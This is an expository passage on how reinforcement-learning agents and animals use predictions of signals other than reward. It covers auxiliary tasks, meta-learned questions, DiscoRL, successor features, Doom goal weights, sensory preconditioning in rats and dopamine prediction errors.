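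In an easier version, a point required only four units. An agent that stood in the middle collected exactly four in the eight calm steps between gusts, so it never needed shelter. Agents without a co-agent learned to do this. Agents with the oracle did worse, even though its warnings were perfectly accurate. The researchers explain this by the agent's need to learn to ignore the bit. This is plausible, since the agent's table had separate entries for the same situation with the bit on and with it off, and the agent had to learn to take the same action in both cases.

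An inaccurate prediction could also be useful. One co-agent had no clock, only a constant feature and the wind sensor. As the wind approached, its accumulation prediction fell and its countdown prediction rose, the opposite of what each should have done. With a step size of 0.1, this co-agent was still competitive with the others. If a prediction that moves the wrong way happens to cross its threshold at the right moment, the bit changes just before the wind does. A learning agent can use that change, though it may have to learn that 0 is the warning. The hand-written agent would do the wrong thing with the same signal.

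This trick depended on careful tuning. With a step size of 0.01, the accumulation version without a clock earned about 30 points per episode on the regular schedule but less than 0.01 when the time between gusts varied. The countdown version earned almost nothing on any schedule. Pilarski and colleagues conclude, as Kearney and colleagues did from their Minecraft agent, that a prediction's accuracy doesn't necessarily determine how useful it is.

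### A person as the receiver

The researchers then replaced the agent with a person in virtual reality. Pandemic restrictions kept them from recruiting volunteers, so the only participant was a 40-year-old member of the team, who played 90 rounds of five minutes each. He stood in the middle of a snowy clearing to collect heat and walked to the edge for shelter. A controller in his right hand vibrated when the co-agent sent a 1. Filling up on heat took about 27 seconds, but the calm spells lasted only 12 to 22 seconds, so he couldn't finish between gusts. Random bird calls and wind noises made it harder to keep time by counting.

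The participant didn't score significantly more points with a co-agent than without one. On the regular schedule, the wind caught him significantly less often with either of two co-agents. When the interval varied at random, only one of them helped, and when it drifted gradually, neither did. The study had only one participant, who already knew the system well, so its results are weak evidence about people in general, although the team hid the order of the conditions from him and had others analyse the results.

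One co-agent had a fine clock, with a separate feature for every half-second since the last gust, and the other had a coarse clock, with features that covered longer and longer stretches of time. The co-agent with the fine clock could eventually predict more accurately, but learning started over each round, and a round contained only about 15 gusts. On the regular schedule, the co-agent with the coarse clock gave reliable warnings after the second gust, while the other took until the sixth or seventh. The participant relied more on the co-agent with the coarse clock. In the simulation, where the agents had millions of steps to learn, the fine clock had done as well or better.

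In his notes, he describes using the same vibration in several ways. Sometimes he left when he felt it. Sometimes he left earlier, by his own count, and used the vibration to check whether he was counting at the right speed. Once he trusted the co-agent, he would also take the risk of staying if he was nearly full when he felt the vibration, hoping to finish before the wind came. He completed a point between the warning and the wind 14 times, 13 of them with the coarse clock. The co-agent used the same rule for sending the bit throughout, whether he left or stayed.

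### When acting on a prediction makes it false

A prediction can go wrong because something acts on it. Suppose a line on the floor marks the last point where a robot can brake in time to avoid a wall. Each time the robot reaches the line, it estimates the probability that it is about to hit the wall and brakes if the estimate is above 0.5. The estimate starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1.

The robot hits the wall on its first seven approaches, which raises the estimate to 0.52. On the eighth it brakes and avoids the collision, so the estimate falls to 0.47. On the ninth it therefore drives on and hits the wall, which raises the estimate to 0.52 again. From then on, it crashes on every second approach.

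More training wouldn't help. The prediction is about the robot's actual behaviour, which depends on the prediction, so no estimate can be correct. If the estimate is above 0.5, the robot brakes and the true probability is 0. If it is 0.5 or less, the robot drives on and the true probability is 1.

(The opposite can happen too. If a robot cuts its motors whenever it predicts that it is about to stop, every confident prediction of stopping comes true.)

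The solution is to predict what would happen under a fixed target policy, as Sutton and colleagues did with their time-to-obstacle prediction. If the wall is 30 steps of driving away, then "30 steps if I drive on" is still correct when the robot brakes. Off-policy learning also keeps braking from changing the estimate, because the target policy never brakes and the importance ratio for braking is therefore 0. In the example, the estimate would reach 0.52 after seven collisions and stay there, and the robot would brake every time from then on.

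The correct prediction for driving on is 1, but the estimate never gets past 0.52 because the robot no longer collects the experience that would raise it. That estimate is enough to keep the robot safe, but if somebody replaced the wall with a curtain, the robot would keep braking for it indefinitely. To discover the change, it would have to drive on occasionally, which would mean hitting the wall if it were still there.

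In classical conditioning and in Frost Hollow, the problem doesn't arise, because the response has no effect on the predicted event. Food arrives whether or not the dog salivates, and the wind blows whether or not anybody takes shelter. The co-agents could therefore predict what would actually happen and stay correct after the agent had learned to respond. If they had instead predicted the agent's loss of heat, they would have learned to predict no loss once the agent sheltered successfully, and the warnings would have stopped. The rabbit's blink is an intermediate case, because it doesn't prevent the puff of air but does keep it out of the eye. A prediction of the puff therefore stays correct after the rabbit learns to blink, while a prediction of the sting does not.

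In the cat study, too, the response had little chance of preventing the predicted event, because the electrodes moved one limb and the predictions were about the other. None of these experiments tests how well Pavlovian control works when the response prevents the predicted event, as braking and many of the most useful responses do.

### Where the response comes from

Evolution presumably gave the dog its salivation response, whereas in the cat study the designers chose the response, as well as the signal to predict and the threshold. The study shows that a program can produce useful behaviour by acting on a prediction of something other than reward, but the designers had already worked out which behaviour would be useful. The learning agent in Frost Hollow is a partial exception because it learned its own response to the bit, though by maximising a reward that the designers had defined.

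Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, combine a fixed response with learned choices. Four simulated agents search a walled area for a radio transmitter and finish when they have located it to within half a metre. Doorways, which the researchers call gates, can lead to a clear line of sight to the transmitter. Some other areas have no GPS signal, so the agents lose track of their own positions there.

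Each agent learns ordinary action values Q(s, a) by Q-learning and, separately, a Pavlovian value V(s) for each location. When it chooses a move, it gives each action the score

Q(s, a) + β g(s, a)

and usually takes a high-scoring one, where β sets the strength of the Pavlovian part. Adding V itself to every score would leave their order unchanged, so the designers wrote a rule, g, that treats actions differently. It equals +|V| for a move into a gate from a place with no line of sight, −|V| for a move into an area without GPS, and 0 for any other move.

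The vertical bars mean that g doesn't depend on whether V is positive or negative. Suppose β is 1, and the Q-values are 4 for moving into a gate and 6 for moving elsewhere. If V is either 3 or −3, the gate's score rises to 7 and the agent will probably choose it. Learning determines how strong the push is, but the designers decided in advance that it would be towards gates and away from areas without GPS.

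These Pavlovian values also predict the agent's reward, so they are less general than the predictions in Frost Hollow. The reward includes a bonus of 8 for entering a gate in this way and a penalty of 8 for entering an area without GPS. The researchers assume that the agents have already learned what these features mean.

In the first episode, some agents went round in loops or strayed into areas without GPS. By the hundredth, they mostly avoided those areas and passed through the gates more reliably, and by the 1,200th they finished the task in 31 steps. Shan and colleagues report that the full system, which also includes a planning component, learned faster than standard methods and spent less time where positions were uncertain. Agents with only the instrumental part eventually learned to use the gates, but they took longer and were less consistent. The bonus and penalty also count towards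 the ordinary Q-values, so an agent has a reason to prefer gates even without the fixed response.

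## Experiments in which predictions feed learned choices

In the cat study, designers decided what should happen when a prediction crossed its threshold. A learning system can also find out for itself what to do about a prediction, as the Frost Hollow agent did with its warning bit. Predictions of signals other than reward can affect learned behaviour in at least four ways:

- Learning the prediction improves features that the policy also uses, although the policy never reads the prediction itself.
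- A learned training rule reads the prediction when it calculates how the policy should change.
- The policy takes the prediction as an input.
- The agent makes several predictions for each action, and a separate set of weights turns them into a ranking.

Changing a prediction in a finished agent just before the agent acts may change its action if the policy takes the prediction as input or if the agent uses a set of weights to rank it. The action will not change if the prediction was used only to shape features or as input to a training rule.

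### Predictions as practice

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built UNREAL, an actor–critic agent that plays video games from screen images. The early layers of its neural network turn the images into features, and separate output layers turn those features into action probabilities and a value estimate. The researchers also gave the network more outputs, which they call auxiliary tasks.

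One of these tasks is pixel control, which divides the central part of the image into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each cell has its own control demon, which learns by Q-learning how much the agent could make the cell's pixels change. The demon's cumulant is the average change in those pixels since the previous frame. The other two tasks concern reward. In one, the agent predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. The other gives the critic extra training on stored experience.

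Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the errors of all the outputs at once. A feature that helps with pixel control can therefore develop before the agent has found any reward, which matters in games where rewards are rare. Jaderberg and colleagues compare this to a baby that learns to see as much red as possible. The baby would have to learn to pull a red object closer, move towards one, or cry until a parent brings one, and those skills would help with many other goals.

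UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a 3D game with mazes to explore, fruit to collect and opponents to tag. The same agent without auxiliary tasks averaged 54%, and UNREAL matched its best score with about a tenth of the experience.

UNREAL also had the two reward-related tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate pixel control. Jaderberg and colleagues compared image-based tasks on three maze levels. Learning to control the pixels helped more than predicting their next change, which helped more than learning to reproduce the image. Agents that reproduced the image learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than agents with no extra task. The researchers suggest that these agents concentrated on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view.

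Pixel control affected how UNREAL played, but the agent never used pixel-control values to choose its actions. After training, an engineer could delete those outputs without changing what the agent did. Horde's control demons likewise did not direct behavior during the random spinning.

### Learning which questions to ask

UNREAL's cumulants were chosen by hand, which requires guessing in advance what will help. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) trains a second neural network to choose them. This question network receives the next few observations and outputs a set of cumulants and, in the Atari experiments, their discount factors. The agent's own network learns to predict the resulting sums, always under the agent's current policy.

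The question network uses future observations, so the system must wait a few steps to calculate a cumulant. Veeriah and colleagues point out that the delay is acceptable because the agent needs neither the questions nor the answers to select its actions.

The question network learns as follows:

1. The agent makes several updates, typically ten. Each one improves both its performance on the main task and its answers to the current questions.
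2. The system adds up the agent's losses on the main task after these updates.
3. It calculates how a small change to the questions would have changed that total, and adjusts the question network to lower it.

In symbols, with η for the question network's weights, θₖ for the agent's weights after k updates, L for the main-task loss and α for the step size, the last step is

η ← η − α ∇η [ L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + … + L(θ_K) ]

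This is called a meta-gradient because the calculation passes through the agent's own learning. The calculation needs to look several updates ahead. In a small navigation task, the questions did not help when K, the number of updates, was 1 or 2. Performance generally improved as K rose, although K = 50 worked less well than K = 25.

If the main task also trains the shared features, it is hard to tell how much the questions contribute. Veeriah and colleagues therefore let the main task train only a simple output layer on top of the features, so the features had to come entirely from answering questions. The agents still found optimal policies in two small navigation tasks and did about as well as a strong standard agent on three Atari games. Agents that used fixed random questions or reward prediction learned notably worse policies in the navigation tasks, and agents that used reward prediction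 or pixel control learned almost nothing on the Atari games.

So the choice of question matters a lot when nothing else shapes the features, but less in normal training, where the main task shapes them too. In normal training on 57 Atari games, no auxiliary task beat the plain agent on every game. Even on the ten games where pixel control had helped most, the discovered questions brought large gains in six, small gains in two and losses in two.

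These predictions complicate the idea that a history of guiding behaviour makes a value directive. Training kept these questions because learning the answers led to more reward, so the answers have a history of improving behaviour. But the policy never used the answers, only features that developed while the network was learning them. By contrast, training adjusts an ordinary Q-value while the agent acts on it.

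### Predictions without a fixed meaning

A GVF question has a right answer even when the question is discovered. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) dropped the requirement that predictions answer such a question. Its agents output a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning, and a learned update rule determines what the numbers come to predict.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025, *Nature*) developed this idea on a much larger scale. Its system, DiscoRL, replaces a hand-written learning rule such as Q-learning with a neural network called the meta-network. Each agent outputs its action probabilities and a set of predictions. The meta-network takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the action probabilities and the predictions. The agent then moves its outputs a little towards these targets.

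The meta-network starts with random weights, so its predictions have no particular meaning at first. Many agents then learn from the same meta-network, each in its own game, and a meta-gradient adjusts the meta-network so that the agents collect more reward. A prediction can acquire any meaning that helps increase that reward.

Oh and colleagues trained one version of DiscoRL on 57 Atari games and another on 103 environments. Both can train new agents in environments not used in the discovery, and the researchers report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. They also found that the predictions contained information about events a moderate time ahead, including large rewards and the entropy of the agent's future policy, which measures how undecided the agent will be. Entropy is high when an agent spreads its probability evenly over many actions, and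 zero when it is certain to take one.

The predictions affect the policy only through the meta-network. For example, if an agent has a 50% probability of turning left and its predictions indicate a large reward there, the meta-network might set a target of 60%, and the next update might raise the probability to 51%. Erasing the predictions just before the agent moves would not change that probability. But if the agent keeps learning without them, the meta-network will calculate different targets, and the agent's behaviour will eventually change. In contrast, UNREAL's training never uses the pixel-control values to calculate what the policy should be.

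In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used the DiscoRL framework to test whether a learning rule could develop from randomly generated games. He trained a meta-network on sixteen such games, then used it to train new agents, and compared them with agents trained by the same network at its initial random weights. The trained network did better on all 26 games he tested, including six designed by people. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the average score was 47 with the trained network and −185 with the untrained one.

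This comparison isolates the effect of training the rule, but not the contribution of the predictions, because the rule also takes actions and rewards as inputs. To isolate that contribution, one could train a second rule without the predictions as inputs and measure how much worse its agents do.

Gaspard also tested the released rule from the 103 environments. It did better than DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, on two of the six human-designed games and worse on the other four. He used small networks and only 4 million steps per agent, whereas Oh and colleagues used large image-processing networks and much longer training. The result suggests that the rule's advantage doesn't carry over to every setting, but it isn't a failed replication because the setups differed so much.

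It is hard to say what would make a DiscoRL prediction false, because its target comes from a meta-network that is trained only to increase the agents' reward. The correct value of a light prediction, by contrast, depends only on its question functions and the world. If a DiscoRL prediction stopped tracking large rewards and the agents did better as a result, training would reinforce the change. Researchers can still find that the prediction carries information about the future, but they can't check it against a definition of what it was supposed to predict.

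### Driving from a list of predictions

Other agents use predictions when they choose actions. Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning*, trained vehicles to stay between lane markings. One network learned GVFs from camera images. A second network, which never received the images, learned to drive from those predictions, the current speed and the last action.

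The cumulants were the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the road. The target policy was to keep doing roughly what the vehicle had just done, so the predictions estimated, for example, how far off centre the vehicle would get if it kept steering the same way.

The choice of target policy matters because a good driver stays in the centre on bends as well as on straight roads, so predictions about the driver's own future would be close to zero everywhere and contain almost no information about the road. Suppose a car is centred on a straight stretch just before a bend. If it carried on straight, its distances from the centre over the next four steps would be 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 metres. Ignoring later steps, a discount factor of 0 gives a prediction of 0, a factor of 0.5 gives 0.2, and a factor of 0.9 gives about 0.77. The longer predictions therefore give warning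 of the bend. Like the time-to-obstacle prediction, they also stay correct when the vehicle does something else.

Learning such predictions from recordings of people driving raises a problem. The importance ratio requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, and nobody knows the exact probabilities behind a person's steering. Graves and colleagues estimate them with a classifier that learns to tell the driver's actions from uniformly random ones. If the classifier gives a probability g that an action came from the driver, the estimate is

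μ(a | s) = η(a | s) × g / (1 − g)

where η is the random policy. Suppose there are four possible actions, so η is 0.25 for each, and the classifier gives 0.75 for driving straight. The driver's estimated probability of going straight is then 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

The researchers compared several versions in a racing simulator, using most of its 40 tracks for training and six for testing. The best version, which used predictions over five time scales, beat one that learned from images alone. On many test roads, it also beat one that received the images plus the car's exact current position and angle. Both of those versions had a much larger input, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of prediction from the benefit of a short list of relevant numbers.

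A version with a discount factor of 0 separates these benefits better, because its input was just as compact but predicted only one step ahead. It drove very well early in training and then got worse. A version whose only discount factor was 0.95 did the same, so a single longer horizon wasn't enough either. Only the version with five time scales drove as smoothly as a conventional controller that used the exact position. The main results cover only the three test tracks that at least one learned agent completed.

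The researchers then trained a small wheeled robot, the Jackal, entirely on recorded data. On a rectangular test road, the policy with GVF inputs earned 2.68 units of reward per second, compared with 1.26 for a policy trained directly on images from the same data. In the opposite direction, the GVF policy earned 2.29, while the image-based policy scored −0.13 because it failed immediately. Damaged lane markings made no real difference to the GVF policy on this road but lowered its reward by 10 to 14% on two others.

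The GVF policy's prediction network learned from separate measurements of position and angle, while the image-based policy received them only combined into a single reward. This gave the GVF policy an advantage that doesn't come from prediction itself, so the robot experiment shows the benefit of learning about the right signals as well as of predicting their future values.

If an engineer altered a prediction while the robot was driving, the robot would generally steer differently. The driving network had to learn from reward to steer right when the robot was predicted to drift half a metre to the left, because the prediction itself doesn't specify an action. Reversing the sign of every position and angle prediction in a finished robot would presumably make it steer off the road, but if the signs had been reversed from the start of training, the robot should have learned to drive just as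 well.

In a later version of the study, *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration* (2021), Graves, Nguyen and colleagues trained the prediction network first and kept the driving network's errors from changing it. Otherwise, learning to drive from reward could gradually turn a prediction of lane position into some other number more useful for steering.

### A memory made of predictions

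In *General Value Function Networks*, Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) build a system's whole memory out of GVFs. Their networks are recurrent, so they carry a list of numbers from one step to the next as a summary of what has happened so far. Each number has to be the answer to a specified predictive question, whereas in an ordinary recurrent network it can stand for anything.

One test environment is a grid with coloured walls, where an agent can see only the colour directly in front of it. Everything looks white from the middle, so the agent can't see which way it is facing. A useful prediction is whether it will see red if it goes forward until it hits a wall. The cumulant is 1 on seeing red and 0 otherwise, and the sum stops at the wall. If the agent keeps its predictions for all the walls up to date as it turns, it can always determine which way it is facing.

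One prediction can also serve as the cumulant of another, as the touch prediction did in Minecraft, but Schlegel and colleagues show that such links must not form a loop. If two predictions are each other's cumulants, with a discount factor of 0.95, and both start at 1, the next update sets both to 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95. The update after that sets them to about 3.8, and they continue to grow without limit.

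The most informative comparison is with an ordinary recurrent network that learned the same GVFs as auxiliary tasks. Only the GVF network's memory consisted of the predictions themselves. Schlegel and colleagues found that GVF networks could have a notable advantage, mainly because their performance depended less on how many past steps the training procedure took into account. They also found that the choice of GVFs matters.

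These experiments tested prediction, not control, so they don't show that an agent with such a memory would make better decisions. If a policy used the memory as input, though, changing one number in it could affect many actions, because the network uses each step's list of numbers to calculate the next.

### Successor features

When a policy network takes predictions as input, the agent's goal is spread across the network's weights along with everything else the network has learned. Successor features represent the goal separately. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan, which introduced the successor representation. It predicts how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. Successor features extend this to any list of features.

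Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of several cumulants:

r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

For each cumulant, the agent learns an ordinary GVF, ψᵢ(s, a), all with the same target policy and discount factor. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the action value is the same weighted sum of the predictions:

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + …

Suppose a delivery robot can take an upper or a lower corridor, and it has learned to predict parcels delivered and motor heat for a target policy that always drives fast. It predicts 6 parcels and 8 units of heat for the upper corridor, and 4 parcels and 2 units of heat for the lower one. The robot's program always picks the action with the highest weighted sum of these two predictions.

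| Weight per parcel | Weight per unit of heat | Upper corridor | Lower corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 | 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 | Upper |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Lower |

The predictions are the same in both rows, and so is the program. (In the light-sensor example, getting the opposite choice from the same table required a different program.)

The agent can learn the predictions before anyone has chosen the weights, so it needs no reward to learn them. It can then take on a new goal as soon as it receives new weights. But the goal has to be expressible in terms of the cumulants. If the building's owner starts to care about noise, changing the weights on parcels and heat will make the robot quieter only by luck.

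Another limit is that the predictions for the upper corridor are for a target policy that keeps driving fast. If the robot drove slowly there, it might deliver 5 parcels and produce only 2 units of heat. With the second set of weights, that is worth 5 − 1 = 4, more than the 3 predicted for the lower corridor, but the table has no entry for slow driving.

A standard remedy is to learn a table for each of several target policies and judge each action by its highest weighted sum in any of the tables. Suppose the slow table's entry for the lower corridor is 3 parcels and 1 unit of heat, worth 2.5. The best sums are then 4 for the upper corridor and 3 for the lower, so the robot goes up and, by the same method, drives slowly once it is there. An extension of the policy-improvement theorem shows that if the predictions are exact, an agent that chooses this way does at least as well as it would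 under any of the target policies. It may still miss a better policy that isn't a combination of the target policies.

### New goals in Doom

Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, tested goal weights in the shooting game Doom. Their agent sees the screen and three measurements: ammunition, health and the number of monsters it has killed. For each of 256 possible actions, it predicts how much each measurement will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. It then multiplies each prediction by a goal weight, adds up the results for each action, and usually takes the action with the highest total.

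These predictions estimate the change in a signal by a particular moment, not its sum over time, so they are not strictly GVFs. The agent also learns them without bootstrapping, by waiting to observe the outcome. But they play the same role as successor features. *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks* (2019), which extends the method, gives an example of a goal with weights of 0.5 for ammunition, 1 for health and −1 for kills. This goal values health twice as much as ammunition and discourages the agent from attacking.

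Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained one agent with a new random goal in every episode, drawing each weight from between −1 and 1. They then gave it five specific goals. These are its average measurements at the end of an episode:

| Goal (ammunition, health, kills) | Ammunition | Health | Kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 49.3 | 94.3 | 28.9 |
| Kills only (0, 0, 1) | 21.8 | 70.9 | 24.6 |
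| Pacifist (1, 1, −1) | 89.4 | 83.6 | 0.0 |
| Waste ammunition (−1, 0, 0) | 0.9 | −8.6 | 1.7 |
| Health only (0, 1, 0) | 3.0 | 69.6 | 7.9 |

The same trained network performed well both as a fighter and as a pacifist, depending on its goal. A second agent, trained only on the mixed goal, made 33.6 kills with that goal, so training on random goals reduced the first agent's kills by about five. But with the pacifist goal, the second agent killed nobody and ended with an average health of −2.

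Giving a measurement more weight doesn't guarantee that the agent gets more of it. The agent ended with less health when only health had weight than when kills and ammunition did too, and it killed fewer monsters when only kills had weight. Its predictions reach at most 32 steps ahead, less than four seconds of play. With so short a horizon, an agent that weights only health probably leaves monsters alive that shoot it later, and one that weights only kills probably neglects the health it needs to keep fighting.

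To measure the benefit of predicting several things, the researchers tested agents with some predictions removed, using a version of the maze with varied wall textures. The full agent averaged 22.6 kills per episode, and an agent that predicted only kills averaged 10.3. Limiting the predictions to 32 steps ahead lowered these figures to 17.2 and 5.0. This is good evidence that the extra predictions help, but it doesn't show how. They may improve the network's features, as auxiliary tasks do. Also, an agent that doesn't predict its health can't take health into account when it chooses actions.

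The agent's goal weights rank the predictions, but they are also an input to the network that makes them. The network needs this input because how much health the agent will have in 32 steps depends on what it does in the meantime, which depends on its goal. A new goal therefore changes the predictions as well as their ranking, so Dosovitskiy and Koltun's results don't show the effect of changing the ranking alone. A cleaner test would keep the goal input fixed and change only the weights in the final sum. With successor features, changing the weights leaves the predictions the same, because each table has a fixed target policy.

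### Where the goal is

An agent with successor features stores its goal in the weights and its knowledge in the predictions, while an ordinary Q-value combines the two. Suppose the delivery robot's Q-value for the upper corridor falls from 5.2 to 2. Its owner may have started to care more about heat, changing the weight from −0.1 to −0.5. Or the corridor may have become much harder on the motors, so that driving there now produces 40 units of heat, which gives 6 − 0.1 × 40 = 2. The Q-value alone doesn't show which change occurred, but the separate weights and predictions do.

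An engineer could send the robot down the lower corridor by changing either a prediction or a weight, but the two changes have different effects. If the engineer falsely sets the predicted heat for the upper corridor to 40, the robot avoids that corridor but behaves the same elsewhere. If it ever goes there again and keeps learning, its temperature readings will correct the prediction. If the engineer instead changes the heat weight to −0.5, the robot becomes more reluctant to produce heat everywhere, and no temperature reading counts as evidence against the new weight.

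This arrangement therefore separates description from direction more cleanly than the others. The driving robot's predictions were also purely descriptive, but a single network combined its goal with its driving skill. In DiscoRL, even the meaning of the predictions depends on what earns reward.

The separation is still limited, because the direction comes from the weights and the program together. Reversing the sign of every weight has the same effect as switching to a program that picks the lowest total.

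An agent may also have to learn its weights by comparing the rewards it receives with the cumulants at each step. The weight for a parcel is then an estimate of how much reward a parcel brings, and it can be wrong in the same way as a prediction of heat. If the owner stops rewarding parcels, the robot will learn this from its rewards and lower the weight. The weights still rank the actions, but they also describe what the owner rewards.

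## Evidence from animals that learn without reward

An agent with successor features can learn its predictions before it has a goal, and act on them once it receives one. Rats seem able to do something similar. Psychologists study this ability with a procedure called sensory preconditioning, which has three stages:

1. A rat hears a tone and then sees a light, several times, and gets no food.
2. The light comes on without the tone, and food follows. The rat learns to go to the food port when it sees the light.
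3. The tone sounds alone. The rat goes to the food port, although food has never followed the tone.

The rat learned that the tone leads to the light when neither had been paired with food. In ordinary classical conditioning, by contrast, food arrives while the animal is learning about the cue.

A learner that predicts only reward couldn't do this. Suppose γ is 0.9. In the first stage the light's value is 0, so the TD error when the light comes on is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the tone's value stays at 0. In the second stage the light's value might rise to 8, but the tone is absent, so its value doesn't change. A GVF with the light as its cumulant would start learning at once, because its first TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.

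### Searching for food but not working for the sound

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, ran a version with four sounds and 22 rats. For some rats, white noise came before a tone and a clicker came before a siren, while for others the sounds had different roles. Each pair played 12 times without food, and the rats spent little time in the food port during any sound. Over the next four days, they heard the tone 48 times, each time followed by two sugar pellets, and the siren 48 times with no food.

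The clicker is the control. The rats had heard it as often as the noise, and like the noise, it had always come before another sound, but that sound didn't lead to food. In the final test, the rats spent more time in the food port during the noise than during the clicker. The reported statistics imply an average difference of about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

Before that test, the researchers had removed the food port and put in two levers. Pressing one lever played the noise for two seconds, and pressing the other played the clicker. The rats pressed both rarely and about equally. When the levers played the tone and the siren instead, the rats pressed more for the tone than for the siren. Rats will normally work to hear a sound that predicts food, even after illness has put them off the food. Sharpe and colleagues therefore treat lever pressing as a sign that the sound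 itself has a stored value, and conclude that the noise had none.

The researchers tested whether the noise was one step too far from the food by giving another 15 rats the same training in the opposite order, with the food first and the pairs of sounds afterwards. These rats did press for the noise, about as much as for the tone. TD learning predicts this difference. If the tone is already worth 8 when it follows the noise, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 0 = 7.2, and the noise gains value.

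In the first group, the noise sent rats to the food port, but they wouldn't press a lever to hear it. Searching also depends on what the rat currently wants, since rats that no longer want the food normally stop searching when they hear the first sound of such a pair. The first stage therefore looks like pure prediction. The rats learned which sound follows which, and this had no visible effect on their behaviour until one of the sounds led to something they wanted.

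Another possible explanation is that when the tone came with food in the second stage, it reminded the rats of the noise, so that they connected the noise directly with food. The second stage would then have changed what they had learned about the noise, rather than just giving an old prediction a new use. Sharpe and colleagues don't rule this out. They also measured only the time rats spent in the food port during the first stage, so they may have missed other reactions to the noise, such as turning towards where the rats expected the tone.

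### Dopamine and the flavour of milk

If rats learn such predictions by something like TD learning, their brains should contain error signals for things other than reward. Researchers have looked for these signals mostly in dopamine, a chemical messenger released by neurons in the midbrain. These neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. As the animal learns that a cue predicts the reward, the burst moves to the cue, and firing drops if the reward then doesn't arrive. This pattern closely resembles a TD error for reward, which neuroscientists call a reward prediction error. In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested the resemblance by suppressing the burst at the cue, and their results support it.

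*Dopamine Neurons Respond to Errors in the Prediction of Sensory Features* (Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues, 2017) found that dopamine neurons also respond when a reward changes in a way that doesn't affect its value. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the task, in which rats chose between two wells. One well gave three drops of flavoured milk and the other gave one. The researchers occasionally switched either the number of drops or the flavour, which was chocolate or vanilla. The rats liked both flavours equally.

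In five rats without brain lesions, the researchers recorded 46 probable dopamine neurons that responded to reward. These neurons fired more when an extra drop arrived and less when an expected drop didn't. They also fired more when the flavour changed but the number of drops stayed the same, and this increase faded over the following trials. *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations* describes a similar signal in people when they smelled one food odour but expected another they liked just as much.

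Newer TD models account for this by giving each feature of an event its own error. With separate GVFs for chocolate, vanilla and reward, a rat that expects chocolate and gets vanilla has errors of −1, +1 and 0. An ordinary value learner has only the reward error, which is 0. But a neuron that added up all three errors would not respond either, since −1 and +1 cancel out. The models need a further assumption, such as that negative errors count for less. If they count for a quarter, the total is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Such a weighting is plausible for neurons that normally fire slowly, because they have more room to speed up than to slow down.

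Takahashi and colleagues also recorded from rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead. In these rats, the dopamine neurons' response to the milk stayed high after a change of flavour, as if every drop were still a surprise. This suggests that the area helps to supply the prediction. Stalnaker, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors*, found that neurons there fire in anticipation of each drop, not in response to surprises. So the brain may keep the prediction and the error in different places.

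### Errors about neutral sounds

The rats in the milk task were still getting a reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine during the first stage of sensory preconditioning, when there is no reward. They recorded in two parts of the striatum, a deep brain region that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine and helps select actions.

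At first, every sound caused a similar dopamine peak. Over 12 pairings, all the peaks shrank, as they would if the sounds were just losing their novelty, but the peaks for the second sound in each pair, which the rats could predict from the first, shrank faster and further. In the nucleus accumbens, one of the two recording sites, the statistics for 14 rats imply a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations.

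Costa and colleagues then tested two simpler explanations on new groups of rats:

- Perhaps the rats had just got more used to the second sounds. The researchers reversed the order within each pair for five rats, and the peaks for the formerly second sounds returned immediately.
- Perhaps the rats expected some sound, but no sound in particular. With six other rats, the researchers kept the first sounds and exchanged the second ones. Dopamine rose again, although more slowly, over one to three seconds.

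All three groups were small, but each showed the basic pattern. The exchange is particularly informative because every sound was familiar and came at its usual time, so only the combination was new.

These recordings don't show that the dopamine caused the learning. For that evidence, Costa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which dopamine neurons were switched on or off with light. Those experiments showed that the neurons' activity was sufficient and necessary for learning that one neutral cue follows another. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, artificial bursts of dopamine led rats to learn such a link. The rats later searched for food when they heard the first sound but wouldn't work to hear it, so the bursts had produced a learned prediction without adding stored value.

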